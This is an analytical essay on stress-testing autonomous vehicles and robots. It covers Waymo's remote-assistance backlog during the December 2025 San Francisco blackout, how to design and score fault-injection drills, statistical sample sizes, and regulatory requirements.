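After a collision, an Aurora truck immobilises itself once it has stopped, and amber lights above its side mirrors flash alternately to show emergency crews that they can approach. In a drill, a facilitator might say that the crash has cut power to those lights and that a state trooper has called to ask whether the truck could still move. Participants must work out who can answer and how that person would know. Ten minutes later, a second truck reports the fault that preceded the crash, and the commander has to decide whether to ground the fleet.

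Such exercises are good at finding missing phone numbers and unclear authority but poor at finding delays, because a participant can say "we would call in more staff" without having to wait for them to arrive. Aurora's account gives no scenarios or results, so it shows only that the company holds the exercises.

A drill can measure delays only if people do the work with their normal tools. The US government's standard method for planning exercises, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, separates exercises that people talk through from those they carry out. A Waymo job advertisement describes a manager who would use this method to run drills that measure how well operators work and how long each step takes. The advertisement shows what Waymo intends, but not how much of this it has done.

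### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns crossing. But sometimes the driving software first requests confirmation from remote assistance, and the car waits until someone answers.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the power outage in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. The first traffic signals failed at around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for about five hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some cars back because its facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., close to sunset, the cars' requests to staff for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark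 junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

By then the mayor, Daniel Lurie, was dealing with the problem himself. At 5:46 p.m. he texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The messages suggest he did not immediately learn that the service had stopped. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote that her teams had cleared the reported locations before 7 p.m. and had said they would tell him.

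SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It appears to have confused stops with cars. Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., but only 829 of its cars drove there during that time. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

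People had to collect the rest. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports Waymo's figure of 62 retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks, and two cases in which emergency crews moved a car.

At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

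### Why a drill with one car would have passed

Each waiting car was doing what Waymo had designed it to do. In a drill with one car at one dark signal, the software would request remote assistance, a member of staff would answer promptly and the car would cross. The fault lay in the queue for remote assistance, which every car shared, so this was a common-cause failure across a fleet.

Waymo said at the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. KQED reports this as the total Waymo employs, but CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports it as the number on duty at any time. If Waymo employs 70 in total and each works 40 hours a week, only about 17 are on duty at a time on average.

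A queue can form quickly when requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose 20 assistants can each answer one request a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, cars hardly wait, but if 25 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and Waymo's suspension of service, 275 cars are waiting, and a new request takes almost 14 minutes to reach the front.

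The example is only a sketch, since Waymo's filing doesn't include the number of requests or how long each one took. A waiting car also sends no new requests, which slows the growth of the queue, but it may block cars behind it, which may then need help too.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in images from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suspects that companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which could make delays worse than a shortage of staff alone would. For example, if the car at the front of a jam is fortieth in the queue, answering the 39 requests ahead of it may not free anyone on that street.

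CBS News instead reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's filing does not mention lost connections. Almost all the cars eventually drove on, which fits a backlog better than a complete loss of contact, though an unreliable network could also explain this. Smith raised another possibility, that the assistants answered but the cars' software rejected their advice.

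### What Waymo changed and what critics wanted

Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is good evidence that a single car can usually handle a dark junction, but it has little bearing on what happened to the queue. Waymo also wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

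According to Waymo's January filing, an internal alert now warns staff if requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At the March hearing, its representatives said the company had also improved training for hotline staff and introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first. They apologised for the poor communication and said the company had not paused the service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

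City officials objected to firefighters and police having to move the cars, which Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, called being a "default roadside assistance". Waymo's representatives would not tell the hearing how long the cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more staff, and they would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into the cars' software. Waymo had at first refused to give even the number of stops, calling it a trade secret.

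Outside experts disagreed about the remedy. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He told Reuters that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations.

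William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew the opposite conclusion and argued that the cars would have coped better with less human involvement. Waymo's blackout marking is partly in line with his view. It shortens the queue but also removes a check, so a car that misjudges a dark junction is more likely to enter it.

Smith objects to the cars' fallback. He has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a lower limit, so that stopping in a live lane cannot automatically count. Under the standard classification of automated driving, a level 4 vehicle can reach a safe state without human help. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in traffic until somebody answers is arguably level 3, which relies on a person to take over. Smith also wants Waymo to explain incidents more openly, including its cars' failures to stop for school buses.

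Waymo's changes soon proved too narrow. On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks show clogged the streets near the Golden Gate Bridge, and dozens of Waymo cars got stuck. The traffic lights were not the problem this time. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that at one junction, a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* reports that tow trucks had to remove several cars whose batteries had run flat. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and said its roadside team had worked quickly with the authorities to clear the cars.

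Three days earlier, new state rules had taken effect. According to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), they require a hotline that answers within 30 seconds, two-way communication inside each car, and emergency geofencing, which lets emergency services tell the cars to keep out of an area. The federal bill announced that month would set similar requirements, but the summary in the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Rep. Mullin Introduces Bill to Standardize Autonomous Vehicles Protocol During Emergencies* (2026) does not mention exercises. Lurie went further in a letter to the state, quoted by EVwire, saying he wanted companies to demonstrate their readiness for major events "through testing and exercises" before deploying their cars.

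The alternative is to take the cars off the road whenever trouble is likely. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that Waymo agreed to do this in November 2026 before heavy rain and exceptionally high tides. Pausing is a reasonable precaution for a forecast storm, but nobody forecasts substation fires. It also leaves riders without service. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Smith points out that a hospital technician still has to get to work.

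### A drill that would have exposed the backlog

In the main drill, remote assistants sit at their normal screens and answer requests from several hundred simulated cars. The requests include recorded images of dark junctions. A separate team looks after the real fleet. The drill ends at once if a request from a real car waits longer than 30 seconds.

The expected response might be that no simulated car waits in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, the regulator's threshold for a stoppage, and that hotline staff answer within 30 seconds. If the company misses either target, the incident commander should suspend the service within ten minutes. The baseline is an ordinary Saturday evening with the same number of staff.

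The drill leader then raises the request rate until the system fails. Stopping at the rate the company expects would be a mistake, because Waymo's procedure had worked in smaller outages and ran smoothly for the first five hours of this one. If the 20 assistants in the earlier example start with ten requests a minute, and the leader raises the rate by five a minute every 20 minutes, they can just about keep up for the first hour. At 25 requests a minute the queue starts to grow, and eight minutes later new requests wait more than two minutes, which a one-hour drill would have missed.

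While the queue grows, the leader adds events that the commander and staff do not expect. Most of them come from what happened on the day.

| Event in the drill | What it tests | What happened on 20 December |
|---|---|---|
| Signals go dark in a third of the city | Whether anyone prepares before the queue grows | Cars coped for about five hours |
| A depot loses power | Where recalled cars can go | Waymo's own facilities lost power |
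| The utility predicts that power will return within an hour, wrongly | Whether the commander waits for it | The utility's estimates proved too optimistic |
| A dispatcher reports a car blocking a fire engine | Whether staff can find that car and move it first | A dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes |
| A third of the cars lose their mobile connection | Whether cars can clear the road without help | Accounts differ on whether this happened |

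Someone playing a busy dispatcher should make the hotline calls, knowing only a street name and a vague description of the car. If the same staff handle both the hotline and the queue, the drill will show how much one slows the other.

After the debrief, the team should repeat the drill with its improvements switched on. For Waymo, that means marking the area as blacked out and counting how many confirmation requests disappear. The team should also count the simulated cars that then enter a junction when they should have waited, since the confirmations were meant to reduce that risk. It should then change the trigger to a fireworks crowd, a flooded street or a disabled car at the head of a line, because an alert for dark signals would not have detected the jam on 4 July.

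A smaller drill on a closed course can test what the simulation leaves out. For example, ten empty cars line up at a dark junction at night, with a disabled one at the front, and a fire engine has to get through. The crew has had the company's standard training but does not know what is wrong with the car. It can call the hotline or move the car by hand.

Waymo has trained more than 35,000 emergency workers in person at more than 150 agencies. That training teaches crews what to do, but it does not show whether they can do it quickly in the dark or whether the car will respond. According to Lurie's letter, reports indicated that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed" on 4 July.

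## Scoring a drill

After a drill, the team has to turn its logs into a few numbers that others can check. A warehouse manager may have to decide whether the robot can go back to work, and "it usually stopped" is too vague for that decision. The arithmetic is simple, but it is easy to count the wrong runs, leave out the worst failures or claim more than the runs support.

### Checking that the fault took effect

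If a tester sends a command to freeze a camera but the camera's software restarts and clears the fault, the robot drives its route normally and hits nobody. This looks like a perfect response unless someone checks whether the camera stayed frozen.

*EAST* avoids the mistake by treating the request for a fault and the fault itself as separate events. Its software looks for evidence of the change, such as the altered image, the object's new position or the commands that reached the gripper. Without that evidence, the run is invalid. Every attempt ends in one of six outcomes, and the last column below lists a suggested response to each for drill teams.

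| Outcome | What happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure error | The simulator or test equipment broke | Repeat the run |
| Invalid test | Nothing proves that the fault took effect, or records are missing | Repeat the run and report the number |
| No trigger | The fault took effect, but the robot never met the dangerous situation | Report separately |
| Ordinary failure | The robot failed its task without breaking a safety requirement | Check it against the written response |
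| Defended | The robot met the danger and avoided it, stopped or recovered | Check it against the written response |
| Safety failure | The robot met the danger and broke a safety requirement | Fail |

The share of valid tests is

valid tests ÷ (attempts − infrastructure errors)

In one EAST experiment, 515 of 600 attempts to generate a test (86 percent) produced a valid one. A low share suggests a problem with the injection method, and readers need the number to judge the rest of the score.

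The choice of denominator can noticeably change the collision rate. Suppose a team tries to freeze the warehouse robot's camera 100 times. The freeze fails to take effect 12 times, the robot never comes near the dummy in another 20 runs, and it hits the dummy in 7 of the remaining 68. The collision rate is 7 percent if the team divides by all attempts, 8 percent if it divides by the 88 valid runs, and 10 percent if it divides by the 68 runs in which the robot met the dummy. EAST divides by valid runs. The 10 percent figure is the best guide to what happens when a camera freezes near a person.

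The team should write its rule for which runs are valid before the drill, and apply it using the injection log before anyone looks at the outcomes. Otherwise people may be tempted to find a reason to discard an embarrassing collision. Missing records need particular care because the fault may have caused the gap. If overloading the robot's computer also stops it from writing its log, discarding runs with incomplete logs could remove the worst results.

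The scoring software needs a check too. EAST pairs faulty runs with control runs that go through the same steps without an effective fault. If the software attributes the outcome of a control run to a fault, the scoring is wrong.

### The measures

Suppose the team now makes 70 attempts. Test equipment fails in four, and the freeze does not take effect in six, which leaves 60 valid runs. In the written response, the robot begins braking within 0.6 s of the freeze and stops within 1.65 m. The dummy is 2.0 m away. The team also runs the robot for 20 hours without injecting any faults.

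| Measure | Formula | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | runs in which the monitor reports the fault ÷ valid runs | 57 ÷ 60 = 95% |
| Detection delay | time of detection − time the fault began | Median 0.48 s, longest 0.71 s |
| Time to the safe state | time the robot comes to rest − time the fault began | Median 1.48 s |
| Share reaching the safe state | runs that meet the written response ÷ valid runs | 54 ÷ 60 = 90% |
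| Diagnostic coverage | Σ(*λᵢ* · *cᵢ*) ÷ Σ*λᵢ* | 89% |
| False alarms | alarms without a fault ÷ hours without an injected fault | 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 per hour |
| Needless stops | stops that no hazard required ÷ hours without an injected fault | 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35 per hour |
| Closest approach | smallest distance to the dummy during the run | Median 53 cm, smallest 0 |

In three runs the monitor never detected the freeze, and the robot hit the dummy. Those runs have no detection delay and drop out of the median, so a report that gave only the median delay would make the monitor look reliable. In two more runs the monitor detected the freeze after the 0.6 s limit. Counting only detections within the limit lowers the detection rate from 95 to 92 percent, and the 92 percent figure is more useful. The injector and the robot also need to share a clock, since a timing error of 0.1 s is a sixth of the limit.

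Detection and reaching the safe state need separate scores because one can happen without the other. In one of the 60 runs, the monitor reacted in time, but weak brakes let the robot roll too far. In another drill, the robot might stop safely because its laser scanner detected the dummy, even though the camera monitor missed the freeze and needs repair.

Diagnostic coverage combines the detection rates for several faults, weighting each by how often the fault occurs. In the formula, *λᵢ* is how often dangerous fault *i* occurs, and *cᵢ* is the share of its occurrences that the monitor detects. Suppose a camera freezes 60 times in a million hours, goes black 30 times and slips out of alignment 10 times. The monitor detects 95 percent of freezes, every blackout and 20 percent of misalignments. Coverage is (57 + 30 + 2) ÷ 100 = 89 percent. A plain average of the three detection rates would give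 72 percent, because it would count the rare misalignments as heavily as the freezes. Neither figure accounts for faults missing from the list.

False alarms deserve as much attention as missed faults, because a monitor that alarms constantly will detect every fault. If the camera fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor gives 0.2 false alarms an hour, supervisors will see about 200 false alarms for each real fault, and they may well start clearing alarms without looking. The three other needless stops in the example might be responses to brief real glitches, for which slowing down would have been enough.

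Tsai and Hariri counted how often each monitor switched their simulated car to its fallback. One monitor, which checked only the current state of the mission, detected 41 percent of the faults and used the fallback about 30 times per run on average. With this monitor, the car still completed only 44 percent of its missions, the same share as with no monitor. Their predictive monitor detected more faults and used the fallback about five times per run.

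A harm score should record more than whether a collision happened. A robot that stops 5 cm from the dummy avoids a collision but deserves a worse score than one that stops 50 cm away. If there is a collision, the team should record the impact speed, as Arab and colleagues did when they compared steering with braking. They also distinguish losses that people can recover from, such as a fright or a minor traffic violation, from permanent ones, such as an injury. Average impact speeds can mislead because impact energy grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 1.5 m/s carries nine times the energy of one at 0.5 m/s.

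In the 57 runs with a detection, the robot stopped short of the dummy, and engineers could not have predicted from its closest approaches that it would fail to brake at all in the other three. They can use those distances to judge how well the braking works, but they have to count the misses separately.

### Why task success needs its own score

A run is safe only if the machine meets every safety requirement at every moment. Whether it finished its task is a separate question, so each run has one of four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. *SafeStage* (2026), a test suite for robots that follow written instructions, sets this out in formulas. Let *Sᵢ* be 1 if run *i* completes the task and 0 if not, and let *Vᵢ* be 1 if it breaks a safety requirement and 0 if not. Over *N* runs:

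- task success rate = Σ*Sᵢ* ÷ *N*
- violation rate = Σ*Vᵢ* ÷ *N*
- safe success rate = Σ*Sᵢ*(1 − *Vᵢ*) ÷ *N*
- unsafe success rate = Σ*SᵢVᵢ* ÷ *N*

Three hypothetical robots each carry a bin across a room 100 times with a frozen camera. The written response to this fault is to stop.

| Robot | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Task success rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
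| A | 70 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 25% |
| B | 20 | 1 | 77 | 2 | 21% | 3% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Robot A has the best task score, but it broke a safety requirement in 20 of the 90 runs it finished. Robot C has the best safety score because its motors never started, which a fault-free baseline would reveal. Robot B is probably the one to deploy, though neither the task success rate nor the violation rate alone would show this.

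Researchers who build robot benchmarks know about the problem robot C illustrates. *SafeStage* warns that a robot can get a low violation rate by rarely acting, or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports the share of safe failures alongside how often the robot engages with the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) looked for safe failures in which the robot never touched anything. It found none in 70 of its 81 combinations of robot controller and test suite, and the highest share in any combination was 7.2 percent, so inaction explains little of its safety scores.

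In *SafeVLA-Bench*, robots broke safety requirements far more often in failed runs than in successful ones, so failing a task is usually not a sign of caution. One possible reason is that failed runs expose the robot to more dangerous situations. *SafeManip* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of violations by the number of situations in which a requirement applied. The resulting violation rate was 0.7 to 4.1 percent in successful runs and still about 1.7 to 7 times as high in failed runs. At 2 percent per situation, a robot that meets 20 independent situations during a long task has a 33 percent chance of at least one violation.

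*SafeStage* uses the safe success rate as its main score. This suits a benchmark, where the robot is supposed to finish, but not a drill in which the robot is supposed to stop. All 77 of Robot B's safe failures may be correct stops, yet they would all score zero. A drill should count a run as a pass if the machine reaches the written safe state without breaking a requirement. Safe success is the right pass criterion only when the written response is to carry on, for example because a spare sensor has taken over.

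Some benchmarks also combine safety and task success in one number. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) multiplies each safe success by e^(−*λC*/*T*), where *C* is the robot's accumulated safety cost, *T* normalises it for the length of the run and *λ* sets how strict the scoring is. (This *λ* is not a fault rate.) Suppose one robot has 80 percent safe successes, each with *C*/*T* = 0.1, and another has 60 percent with no cost. The first scores higher at *λ* = 0, by 80 to 60, but lower at *λ* = 5, by 49 to 60. The choice of *λ* can change which robot scores higher, so *ForesightSafety-VLA* is right to treat this number as secondary and rely mainly on the four outcomes.

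### How many runs are enough

If a robot handles a fault correctly with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent runs in a row is *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 59, this is 0.0485, so a robot with a success rate below 95 percent has less than a 5 percent chance of 59 clean runs. Engineers therefore say that 59 runs without a failure support a 95 percent success rate at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a 99 percent success rate at the same confidence takes 299 clean runs.

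| Success rate to support, at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A single failure noticeably lowers the success rate that the runs support. A robot that fails once in 59 runs has passed 98 percent of them, but the result supports a success rate of only about 92 percent. In 299 runs, one failure lowers the supported rate to 98.4 percent, from 99 percent with no failures.

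A team in this position can't claim 95 percent reliability by doing another 34 runs without a failure. The table allows one failure in 93 runs, but only if the team chose that number in advance. Under the new plan, a robot that is exactly 95 percent reliable could pass with either 59 clean runs or one failure in the first 59 followed by 34 clean runs. This raises its chance of passing from 4.9 to 7.5 percent. If the team repairs the robot after the failure, the count starts again because the earlier runs tested the robot before the repair.

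Good robots also often fail small tests. A robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time has only a 55 percent chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. A team that expects about that success rate should plan for 93 runs and allow one failure, or 124 runs and allow two.

The claim applies only to the conditions the team tested. If the team spreads 59 runs evenly over 12 faults, each fault gets about five runs, and even five clean runs support a success rate of only 55 percent for that fault. Testing each fault 59 times would take 708 runs, so the team may have to reserve the larger samples for the faults most likely to hurt someone.

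All of these numbers depend on the runs being independent. A simulator makes its random choices from a starting number called a seed. With the same settings and seed, a well-controlled simulator repeats the run, and all 1,600 exact replays in an EAST experiment matched the originals. Fifty-nine replays of one clean run therefore count as one run, though they are useful for checking that the test is repeatable.

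Changing the seed helps, but runs that share a route or a room layout still tend to succeed or fail together. Tsai and Hariri's 108 runs per monitor came from three seeds and three layouts. They report margins on the success rate of ±8 points with their predictive monitor and ±9 points without a monitor. These are the margins that 108 independent runs would give.

A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *r* is the correlation within a group. If the 108 runs form nine groups of 12 and the correlation is 0.2, they give about as much information as 34 independent runs, and the margin of error for the unprotected car grows from 9 points to about 17. The 0.2 is a guess, since Tsai and Hariri do not report a correlation. The improvement from 44 to 73 percent would probably still be distinguishable from chance, but a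 smaller one would not.

When EAST compares methods of generating tests, it treats each combination of task, robot controller and repetition as one block, and calculates its margins from the 60 blocks. A drill team can similarly group its runs by location, load and time of day, and check whether the failures cluster in a few groups.

### From a score to a risk

To turn a drill's score into a risk in service, the team also needs to know how often the fault occurs:

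unhandled faults per hour = faults per hour × share missed

If a fault occurs once every 1,000 hours and the machine misses it 1 percent of the time, one fault goes unhandled every 100,000 hours. For a fleet of 200 trucks that each drive ten hours a day, that is one every 50 days. A team with only 59 clean runs cannot rule out a 5 percent miss rate, which would mean one unhandled fault every ten days. Each additional type of fault adds to the total.

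Not every unhandled fault hurts someone, so the team may want to multiply by the chance that a person is in the way. For example, a drill may always freeze the camera when a person is 2 m ahead, but a person might be there only 5 percent of the time. This discount is safe only for brief faults, because if a camera freezes permanently and nobody notices, the robot keeps driving until it meets someone.

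The result can then be compared with a target. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driverless vehicles, suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours, as an indicative criterion for the whole driving system. One unhandled fault per 100,000 hours would use up the whole allowance if one in 100 of those faults killed someone. The failure rate is often the least reliable number in this calculation.

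### What official tests ask for

The ISO 26262 standard recommends fault injection in hardware, software and vehicle tests, most strongly at the higher integrity levels. A manufacturer can use another method if it can justify the choice.

It also sets numerical targets for hardware. At ASIL B, the design has to deal with at least 90 percent, weighted by frequency, of the dangerous faults that could defeat a safety goal on their own. The target rises to 97 percent at ASIL C and 99 percent at ASIL D. For faults that could stay hidden until a second one occurs, the corresponding targets are 60, 80 and 90 percent. If the warehouse robot's camera were a car part that relied entirely on its monitor, the monitor's 89 percent coverage would miss even the ASIL B target for faults that act alone.

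Engineers still choose which faults to inject, how many runs to do and which failure rates to use. The targets apply only to random hardware faults, so a car can meet them and still have a software bug.

The United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum passed identical rules under two treaties. Members of the 1958 treaty accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China are not members and voted under the 1998 treaty, which has no such arrangement.

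The rules are not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object to the new Regulation 185. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. Under the 1998 agreement, each country has to start its own process for adopting the rules and can decline in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

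Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case, accept audits of their safety management and monitor their vehicles in service. An amendment proposed in June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have them describe how the vehicle responds to failures, for example by using a fallback or a spare system, or by removing some automated functions. It would also apply the detailed track-test provisions only when somebody conducts or requires such a test.

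According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition, but not how or where. The guidance expects a full stop with the parking brake on. A car could therefore stop in a live lane and count as safe, a practice Bryant Walker Smith objects to.

In April, SAE, the engineering society that defines the levels of automated driving, found a similar gap in the reporting rules. According to the summary of its comment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer need not report a vehicle that reaches its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place, or one that conflicts with other traffic on the way. A fleet could therefore block roads and still have a perfect official record. Drill teams should record where each vehicle stops as well as whether it stops.

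The EU already has binding rules for driverless vehicles, which the Commission has amended since 2022. As first adopted, they require a vehicle to diagnose its own faults, signal major failures immediately and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if it can no longer drive. The vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe, and stop in the "safest possible place". It may resume driving only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. Approval authorities can test any of these requirements, but the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, and the Commission only suggests a figure of 10⁻⁷.

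The required event log would not be enough to score a drill. It records failures, the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre and the moment the vehicle reaches its minimal risk condition, but each timestamp may be wrong by a second. The interval between two timestamps could therefore be wrong by two seconds, which is several times the detection delays that a drill has to measure.

**FAA tests of drones.** In 2022 the FAA certified Matternet's M2 delivery drone under criteria that include a test of "probable failures". The manufacturer must show by testing that such a failure will not make the drone go out of control or leave its permitted area. The tests must cover at least the propulsion system, the radio link, satellite positioning, the control station and any flight-control part whose failure nothing else can compensate for. Each test must take place at the critical phase of flight, with each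 pilot supervising as many drones as the approval will allow.

These conditions make the test suitably demanding by fixing the timing of the fault and the workload of the people involved. The manufacturer and the FAA still have to agree which other failures are probable and which phase of flight is critical for each one. The criteria also don't set a number of repetitions. A single successful test shows only that the success rate is at least 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so the FAA has to rely mostly on engineering analysis and the rest of the flight-test programme for assurance.

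## What fault injection has found in learned robot controllers

Most published evidence on how learned robot controllers respond to faults comes from simulator studies. Five studies from 2026 together cover most of the places where these robots can break. *EAST* describes tests of eight kinds of fault on a two-armed robot. Joy interfered with an arm that follows a language model's plans, and Suh and colleagues blacked out or froze cameras. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked or stiffened an arm's joints. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, changed how the arm and its cameras were set up.

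A drill tests whether a machine detects a fault and reaches a safe state, which requires a monitor and a fallback. Most of these robots had neither. Injecting faults into a controller that can't stop itself shows how well it keeps working, but not whether a complete robot would fail safely.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Monitor | Fallback | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EAST* | Images, instructions, objects, commands, timing | None | None | No |
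| Joy | Object positions, grip, reach, plan text | A check on the plan's text | The arm does not move | No |
| Jo and colleagues | Joints | An estimate of which joint is faulty, in the repaired version | None, the arm carries on | One arm, two joints |
| Suh and colleagues | Cameras | None | None | One arm, ten trials per condition |
| Cui and colleagues | Cameras, calibration, control speed, gripper pads | None | None | No |

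### Eight kinds of fault on a two-armed robot

The method in *EAST* has three stages. In the first, software writes the tests. The researchers collected 107 reports of robot failures and hazards from 15 papers and kept the 81 that described a safety consequence or a dangerous condition they could check for. They sorted these into six kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as collisions and lost grips, plus a seventh category for hazardous situations. They then matched each category to faults that could cause it. The software discards tests that make no sense for a task, removes duplicates, and fixes the order and the random seeds before the first run, so early results cannot influence which tests come later.

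In the second stage, a simulated robot runs each test while the software records evidence that the fault took effect. In the third, the software applies separate rules to decide whether the robot broke a safety requirement and whether it finished its task.

The researchers tested two controllers, ACT and RDT, which turn camera images and joint positions into arm movements. RDT also takes a written instruction. The six tasks were passing a block from one hand to the other, hitting a block with a hammer, putting a container on a plate, serving a burger and fries, opening a microwave and adjusting a bottle.

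To check the faults themselves, the researchers ran each one 200 times:

| Fault | Runs in which the robot met the danger | Runs that broke a safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the target in the camera image | 75% | 42.5% |
| Leave the target out of the instruction | 83% | 33.5% |
| Swap two roles in the instruction | 83% | 33.5% |
| Move or turn an object | 58% | 34% |
| Change an object's friction | 83% | 34% |
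| Override a gripper command | 51.5% | 38% |
| Delay one arm | 81.5% | 34% |
| Let go before the other hand is ready | 100% | 100% |

The last fault applied only to the block handover. Its 100 percent rate is weak evidence about the controllers, because letting go of a block before the other hand has it is already an unsafe release.

Five of the eight faults apply to all 12 pairings of a task with a controller, which gives 60 combinations. The two instruction faults apply only to RDT and add 12, and the handover fault adds two, for a total of 74. In the main experiment, the researchers made 600 attempts and targeted all 74 combinations, but obtained valid evidence for only 63. The gripper override probably accounts for most of the 11 missing combinations. Across the first three experiments, only 69 percent of its tests were valid, compared with 100 percent for each of the other seven faults.

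Of the 515 valid runs, the robot met the intended danger in 392 (76 percent) and broke a safety requirement in 182 (35 percent). In 82 of those 182 runs (45 percent), it also finished its task, so a performance test would have counted them as successes.

In one such run, the fault changed RDT's instruction from putting the container on the plate to putting the plate on the container. The robot first released the container in the wrong place, which the rules define as more than 5 cm sideways or 3 cm vertically from the correct position, but the container was on the plate by the end of the run. The same thing happened in an exact replay and in ten more runs with different random seeds. RDT completed the original task despite the reversed instruction, so it may have relied mostly on the images. The safety rules are also broad, because a container 6 cm off target is dangerous only in some kitchens.

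The violation rates for five of the eight faults lie between 33.5 and 34 percent, although swapping words in an instruction has little in common with changing an object's friction. The rates may be similar because both controllers often handle these tasks clumsily with or without a fault. *EAST* reports no safety failures in 600 fault-free runs, but that may be because its scoring counts a safety failure only if the robot meets the danger that the test targets, and a fault-free run has no such target. Scoring the fault-free runs for the same collisions, drops and misplacements would show how much of the 35 percent the faults caused.

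The researchers also compared their method with random selection from the valid tests. Random selection reached 59 to 63 of the 74 combinations in each repetition, but it exposed 39 distinct failure patterns, while the systematic method exposed 27. This is another reason to keep some random trials.

### A language-model planner and a scripted one

Joy ran 150 simulated pick-and-place tasks in 75 matched pairs. Llama-3, a language model, planned the movements in one run of each pair, and a fixed script planned them in the other. Both runs had the same starting positions, random seed and fault, so comparing them separates failures that any planner would have had from those that come from the language model.

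| Condition | Pairs | Successes with the script | Successes with the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delayed sensor data | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Targets out of reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay and slip together | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted plan | 15 | 15 | 0 |

With the corrupted plans excluded, each planner succeeded in 33 of 60 runs (55 percent), and the two had the same outcome in every pair of runs. Joy concludes that the language model has no reasoning weakness under physical faults, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it gave the planners little chance to differ. Each planner looked at the scene once and wrote a complete plan before the arm moved, so neither could respond when the block slipped. The shared random seed also made the grip slip in the same runs for both.

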